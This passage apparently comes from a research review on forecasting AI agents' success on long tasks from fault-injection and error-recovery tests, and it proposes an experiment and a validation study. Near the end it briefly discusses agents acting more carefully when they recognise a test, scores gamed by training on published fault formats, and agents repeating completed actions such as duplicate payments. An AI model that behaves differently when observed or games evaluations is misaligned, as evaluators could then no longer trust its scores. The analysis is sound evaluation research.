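These results assume that the runs of a task are independent apart from the task's difficulty. If a server problem made several runs fail together, their outcomes would match more often and the hazard would seem to rise. Comparing runs launched at different times protects against problems that affect one group of runs, but not against those that affect all of them. Errors in the human times could hide a rising hazard. Zhao also assumes that the curve fitted to the success rates has the right shape, that METR's choice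 of which tasks to rerun didn't distort the sample, and that the mix of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.

Applying the results to a single run also assumes that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours. If long tasks contain different kinds of problems, the apparent rise could mean only that difficulty for agents grows faster than human working time. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because no task appears in them at two lengths.

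If the hazard clearly rises within each task, recovery may have weakened or the agent may be making errors more often. An evaluator can separate these two explanations by injecting errors at known points.

### The same fault early, midway and late

No published study appears to have injected the same fault at several points in one task and also varied the task's length. In the closest study, *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied only the position, altering user messages and tool results in the early, middle or late part of existing benchmark tasks. For most models, changes in the middle hurt performance most. The researchers suggest this is because agents are more cautious at the start, when they know little about the environment, and have fewer choices left near the end.

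*AgentNoiseBench* measured overall success, not whether the agent repaired a particular fault. Lim and colleagues measured the effect of individual mistakes and found that late ones did less damage than early ones. But the agents made different mistakes at different points, and the late ones may have been milder.

To isolate the effect of run length, an evaluator needs to lengthen the run without changing the part of the task that contains the fault. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes lengthening a task by inserting necessary steps between existing ones or by joining several independent tasks. Joining tasks is better here, because extra steps inside a task could make the fault harder to repair.

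For example, the airline agent could receive a list of 5, 20 or 80 reservations to move to other flights. In each run, the update tool falsely reports success for one reservation, and a second attempt works. This reservation has the same details wherever it appears in the list:

| Reservations on the list | Early fault | Midway fault | Late fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| 20 | 2nd | 10th | 19th |
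| 80 | 2nd | 40th | 79th |

The late faults show the effect of a longer history, because the agent has already handled 3, 18 or 78 reservations and always has one left after the fault. The early faults show the effect of having more work to do, because the agent has always handled one reservation and has 3, 18 or 78 left. If recovery from early faults is worse with 78 reservations left, the agent may be hurrying or giving up, as many agents did in *SkillHorizon*.

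The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Run each list without a fault and save the environment and conversation just before the chosen reservation.
2. Continue from each saved state several times, with the fault and without it. Allow the same number of steps for the chosen reservation every time.
3. Record whether the agent repaired the reservation within a fixed number of steps, and whether the repair lasted until the end of the run.
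4. Record separately whether the agent failed to notice the fault, tried to repair it and failed, or stopped early.
5. Repeat the late faults with an earlier mistake in the history that the agent has already repaired.

The last step separates the effect of a long history from the effect of past mistakes. It also tests whether recovering once makes the next recovery easier or harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study of conventional software by Vogel and colleagues in which the effect of a fault changed over successive failures. It recommends that every recovery result include the timing of the fault and the state left by earlier recoveries.

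This design varies how far into the run the fault occurs, whereas Hu and colleagues varied the takeover depth. An evaluator could vary both, but should change only one at a time.

Evaluators can save a run's state when it reaches the 79th reservation and start each late trial from there, rather than repeating the first 78. But if many runs fail before that point, the late trials will come only from the luckier or easier runs. Software could complete the earlier reservations correctly so that every agent reaches the late fault, although the agent would then have a history of work it hadn't done. Testing both kinds of history on a sample of tasks would show whether the difference affects recovery.

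About 110 independent trials at each of two lengths would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in *SkillHorizon*. Detecting a fall from 99% to 98% would take about 2,300 at each length, but even small falls matter on a long run. Suppose a run contains 30 errors, and the share the agent leaves unrepaired rises steadily from 1% at the start to 3% by the end. A forecast based only on early recovery would put the chance of success at 74%, but the true rate would be about 55%.

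If recovery is the same at every position and length, the evaluator can reasonably use a single repair rate up to the longest run tested. If recovery falls, the forecast should use a separate rate for each part of the run. Extending the decline beyond the longest run tested would be risky, because recovery could change suddenly when the harness starts handling the history differently, such as when it first summarizes it.

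## Testing the forecast against real long runs

To show that recovery scores predict success on long tasks, evaluators would have to fix the scores and the forecasting formula before seeing any results, then test them on long runs that weren't used to build them. The forecasts would also have to be more accurate than those based on short-task success alone.

That last requirement is the hardest to meet. Agents that do well on short tasks usually do better on long ones too, so almost any sensible score will correlate with long-run success. Short-task success also partly reflects recovery, because an agent that makes a mistake and fixes it in time still passes. A recovery score is worth measuring only if it can distinguish between agents that do equally well on short tasks.

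No published study appears to have tested forecasts from fault injection against real runs lasting hours or days. The closest work is *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026), which derives a formula to estimate how far an agent's recovery from a failed tool call falls short of the best possible recovery. The estimates closely matched measured shortfalls on four tool-use benchmarks, but the formula doesn't predict whether an agent will finish a long task.

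Duan and colleagues tried to predict, when an agent made an error, whether the agent would later repair it. Their method used up to five recent steps and caught 59% to 75% of the errors that went unrepaired, depending on the agent. They trained it on earlier errors by the same three agents, so the result doesn't show that it would work for a new one.

### What short-task success leaves unexplained

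Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose forecasting success on a long task from short tasks alone. The evaluator divides the long task into stages, starts the agent on each stage from a correct saved state, and multiplies the success rates. An agent that completes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8^4). Their "horizon residual" is the natural logarithm of the forecast rate divided by the actual rate. If the agent actually completes all four 10% of the time, its residual is ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41. A good recovery score would predict which agents have large residuals.

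Some evidence suggests residuals can be large. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 software bugs arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they built on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures in the chains (318 of 663) were on bugs the same agents could fix from correct code.

Multiplying success rates can also be too pessimistic, as Liu and colleagues' SkillHorizon results show. The last column below treats each of the largest tasks as 16 of the smallest in a row, all of which must succeed:

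| Model | Success on smallest tasks | Success on largest tasks | Forecast for largest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 52.4% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 22.9% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 8.1% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 26.2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 1.9% | Under 0.01% |

The forecast is too low for every model, probably in part because success varied widely among the seven simulated businesses. Grok completed 83% of the largest logistics tasks, while no model completed any of the largest research or factory tasks. Forecasting each task separately, as Peng and colleagues recommend, would be safer here, as it would for the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks.

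The table also shows why evaluators need to measure more than short-task success. Gemini and DeepSeek completed similar numbers of the smallest tasks (165 and 157 out of 210), but DeepSeek completed 55 of the largest and Gemini only 17. Qwen completed more of the smallest tasks than DeepSeek but fewer of the largest, although the gap on the largest (48 against 55) could easily be chance.

Better recovery might explain DeepSeek's advantage over Gemini, but so might better use of a long history or a weaker tendency to give up. Liu and colleagues measured recovery on both small and large tasks but didn't test whether recovery on the small ones predicted success on the large ones, and five models would be too few to answer that convincingly.

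Rankings also change when agents take over failed runs. *Recovery-Bench* reports that GPT-5 did relatively poorly on command-line tasks from a clean start but improved markedly when recovering from another agent's mistakes. A recovery score would help with forecasting if the agents that moved up in recovery tests also moved up on long tasks. Nobody seems to have checked this on the same set of agents.

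### Recovery in passed and failed runs

Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) compares errors in successful and failed runs. Snorkel, which supplies datasets and test environments to AI developers, collected 1,805 runs by eight models on 99 coding tasks. A language model identified about 4,000 errors and judged whether the agent had recovered from each. The last row below follows from the other two:

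| | Passed runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per run | 2.09 | 2.71 |
| Share of errors recovered | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unrecovered errors per run | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Failed runs contained 30% more errors than passed runs, but about seven times as many unrecovered errors. Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer-use and web tasks, where agents repaired an average of 71.9% of errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that failure on long tasks does not depend mainly on how often agents make errors.

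These comparisons are partly circular. A run with a serious unrepaired error can't pass, so passing helps define which errors count as recovered. Task difficulty could also lower both recovery and success. In Snorkel's data, agents recovered from only 16% of errors in which a network address couldn't be found, often because they had no way to fix the problem. A task with a fault like that would have low recovery and pass rates whichever agent attempted it.

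A forecast also has to distinguish between agents, not between runs. Claude Opus 4.5 made 2.09 errors per task and recovered from 87.0% of them, while Qwen 3 Coder made 3.04 and recovered from 83.5%. Qwen therefore left about 0.50 errors unrecovered per task, compared with 0.27 for Opus. Qwen's higher error rate contributed more to that gap than its lower recovery rate did, which weakens Snorkel's claim that recovering from errors matters, not avoiding them.

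### Training an agent to recover

An experiment by Hu and colleagues gives better evidence that recovery affects ordinary success, because they changed the agent's training and kept the model the same. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples that each began with a failed run and ended with a successful recovery. For comparison, they trained another copy on successful runs from the same workflows, with the same total amount of text. They then tested each version on replayed errors and on 184 ordinary tasks from a clean start:

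| Training | Noticed replayed errors | Completed ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 24.5% |

The version trained on recoveries completed about 20 more ordinary tasks than the version trained on successful runs, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On a separate set of web tasks, it completed 34.9%, against 24.1% for the model with no extra training. Some of that second gain may come from extra training in general.

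Recovery training may have taught the model other useful habits, such as checking its work. Another model wrote some of the recoveries when Qwen couldn't produce one. Hu and colleagues capped the ordinary runs at 150 steps and one hour, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training would help in runs lasting several days.

An evaluator who measured only full recovery would have missed most of the improvement. The share of replayed errors the model noticed and its success rate on ordinary tasks both rose by 15 percentage points. But its rate of full recovery rose only from 1.2% to 4.7% when it took over immediately after a mistake, and stayed at zero when it took over 20 or more steps later.

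### When recovery and ordinary success disagree

Across different models, noticing errors is a much less reliable guide. The table averages Hu and colleagues' results over the six takeover depths, with each agent facing errors from its own failed runs:

| Agent | Completed ordinary tasks | Noticed its errors | Fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 24% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 28% | 3% |
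| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 13% | 12% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 28% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 20% | Under 1% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 20% | Under 1% |

Kimi-K3 completed two-thirds of ordinary tasks but noticed at most 18.5% of its errors at any depth. OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1% of the tasks but noticed up to 26.1% of its errors. Models that are better at ordinary tasks therefore don't seem to be consistently better at noticing their past errors.

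This mismatch could make recovery scores useful. Kimi-K3 may succeed on ordinary tasks because it makes few mistakes, but struggle on long tasks, where some mistakes are almost inevitable. A recovery test would reveal that weakness before anyone paid for the long runs.

It could also mean that the scores are useless for forecasting. Because each agent faced its own failures, Kimi-K3's errors may have been harder to notice. Kimi-K3 may also have corrected some without mentioning them, since it fully recovered about as often as it noticed a problem. Its low awareness score would then be of little use for predicting how it would handle a long task.

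Kimi-K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 would make a good test case because they did about equally well on ordinary tasks. Opus noticed more errors, but Kimi-K3 fully recovered from more, so the two recovery scores rank them differently. An evaluator has to choose between the scores before seeing the long runs, because otherwise they could always pick the one that fitted the results.

Dokme and colleagues found a similar conflict when they gave agents the same errors and a plan for repairing them. On one set of tool-use tasks, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 43% of errors and Gemma-4-31B corrected 30%. But Gemma more often finished the task with the error corrected and nothing else damaged, 24% of the time against 19%. On another set of tasks, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, some of them with a duplicate payment. Evaluators therefore also need to decide whether to forecast a passing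 score or work without lasting damage.

A fault-injection score must also vary among agents to predict which will do better on long tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over about two years. Accuracy improved much faster than the paper's overall measure of reliability, which combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well agents predict their own success. This supports measuring reliability separately from capability. But one component of the reliability measure, accuracy with injected faults divided by accuracy without them, was close to its maximum for most models. A validation study therefore needs harder faults, such as silent ones, to distinguish between agents.

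### How deployment differs from the test

A recovery score depends on the harness as well as the model. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that regularly saves an agent's conversation and working files. When the agent thinks it is stuck, it can restore both to an earlier point and keep a note about what went wrong.

The tool raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%, and raised success by 23.2 and 15.8 percentage points in two other harnesses. The gains were modest on tasks that normally needed short runs and much larger on tasks that needed medium or long ones. A forecast made without the tool would therefore be too low for an agent that had it, probably by more on longer tasks.

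Zhuang and colleagues also restarted 50 failed runs from their final states. The agent completed 4 without the tool and 15 with it. These gains may be smaller in ordinary work, because the benchmark reported one unmet requirement each time the agent submitted its work. The tool restores only files, so it can't undo a sent email or a payment.

Recovery tools can fail in ways that a controlled test might miss. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 128 public reports of recovery features in real use. The feature fully rescued the run in 19 reports, partly rescued it in 54 and failed in 45, with the outcome unclear in the other ten. Resuming from a checkpoint worked fully in one of 27 reports, and undoing the agent's changes worked fully in one of 15. When one user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost their own unsaved changes.

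These figures don't measure failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users came from GitHub issues, which people usually file when something breaks. But the reports describe problems that evaluators should test for, such as sessions that resume without their settings and undo commands that miss changes made by a second agent.

Faults in real long runs may differ from those injected in the test. Agents often write a block of code that performs several actions, such as adding an item to a basket, saving an address and placing an order. If the code stops halfway, some of the actions have already taken effect. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) reports that agents rewrote the code and repeated the completed actions in 70.6% of such cases. An evaluator who injected faults only before or after a whole block would miss this problem.

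Developers can also train agents on the test. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimizing for reliability scores can raise them without fixing the underlying problems. Public fault formats make such training easier. For example, Zhu and colleagues published the prompt that generates ToolMaze's silent faults, in which they request errors that would be "OBVIOUS" to a person or an AI. A developer could use the prompt to produce thousands of similar faults for training.

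Agents trained on such faults might learn only to recognize their format. That is roughly what happened to the small model that learned to spot injected Sudoku errors but missed most natural ones. A forecast based on its recovery score would be far too optimistic. But Hu and colleagues' experiment shows that recovery training can bring real improvement, so a higher score after training isn't necessarily misleading. To tell the difference, evaluators can keep some types of fault private and check whether the agent improves on those too.

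An agent might also realize that a fault is part of a test and become more careful than it would be at work. It is unclear how often this happens, but a warning about faulty tools changed results considerably in ToolMaze, and a fault that looks artificial could have the same effect. Copying faults from real logs would reduce this risk, as would comparing injected faults with the same faults occurring naturally.

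### A plan for a validation study

The following study would test whether recovery scores improve forecasts for new models. The numbers are a proposal:

| Part of the study | Number |
|---|---|
| Models | 20 (ten older ones to build the forecasts and ten newer ones to test them) |
| Agents | 40 (each model in a plain harness and in one that can rewind) |
| Long tasks | 70 (60 lasting up to three hours and ten lasting up to two days) |
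| Long runs | 2,800 (each agent attempts each task once) |
| Short runs | 42,000 (1,050 per agent, each about ten minutes) |

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which has 77 tasks in 13 fields and checks the agent's progress every 30 minutes, could supply the three-hour tasks. The researchers would probably have to build the two-day tasks themselves. Running many tasks once each gives more information than repeating a few.

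For the short runs, researchers would choose five stages of about ten minutes from each long task, 350 stages in all, and save a correct state at the start of each. Every agent would attempt each stage twice without a fault and once with one. Half of the faults would come from tools, including some types that nobody had published, and the other half would be replayed mistakes by other agents.

The comparison forecast would use only short-task success. *Agent psychometrics* offers a suitable method, which *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies to coding benchmarks: it predicts success from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. A simple version is

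log-odds of success = a + b × S − D

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. S is the log-odds of the agent's success on the short stages, and D is the difficulty of the long task. The values of a, b and D would come from the older models' long runs. This avoids the overly pessimistic forecasts that result from just multiplying success rates.

The recovery forecast would add one term:

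log-odds of success = a + b × S + c × log(H) − D

H is the agent's estimated hazard from unrepaired errors, with each kind of error weighted by the chance that it ruins the run. The researchers would fit this formula separately to the same older models.

Both forecasts should use the same amount of testing, or the recovery forecast might be more accurate only because it used more data. The comparison forecast would use both fault-free attempts at each stage, and the recovery forecast would use one fault-free attempt and the one with a fault. Each would then draw on 700 short runs per agent.

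The study would proceed in this order:

1. Run the short and long tests on the ten older models and fit both formulas.
2. Publish the formulas, the definition of recovery, and the rules for excluding runs.
3. Run the short tests on the ten newer models and publish both forecasts for every long run.
4. Carry out the long runs and compare the results with the forecasts.

The comparison should use each agent's predicted chance of success, not just the ranking of agents. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) proves that a test recording only which of two actions does better can't distinguish success rates of 90% and 80% from 20% and 10%. Similarly, a forecast could rank every agent correctly and still be badly wrong about whether any of them was ready to use.

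The Brier score is a suitable measure. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the run succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, so lower is better. Reducing the typical error in an agent's predicted chance of success from 15 to 11 percentage points would lower the Brier score by about 0.01, and an improvement of that size is a reasonable minimum for a useful recovery test.

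The study would be expensive but feasible. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the average run took 88.9 minutes and used 9.8 million tokens. At that rate, the study would need up to 33,400 hours of running time and about 220 billion tokens. With 200 runs at a time, it would take about a week, plus the time to build tasks and check results. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, the tokens would cost about $220,000.

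The recovery score would fail the test if it improved the Brier score on the newer models by less than 0.01, or if the 95% confidence interval for the improvement included zero. It would also fail if its average forecast for the two-day tasks was off by more than ten percentage points, even if its forecasts for the three-hour tasks were accurate. Evaluators would then have no good reason to forecast with it instead of short-task success.

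A failure of this kind wouldn't always prove that recovery scores are useless. The 1,400 test runs would come from only ten new models, and runs by the same model tend to give related results. The researchers should therefore calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole models and tasks, which could make it wide. If the whole interval lay below 0.01, the score would add too little to matter. If the interval extended above 0.01, the study would need more models, and the researchers should decide how many before they start.
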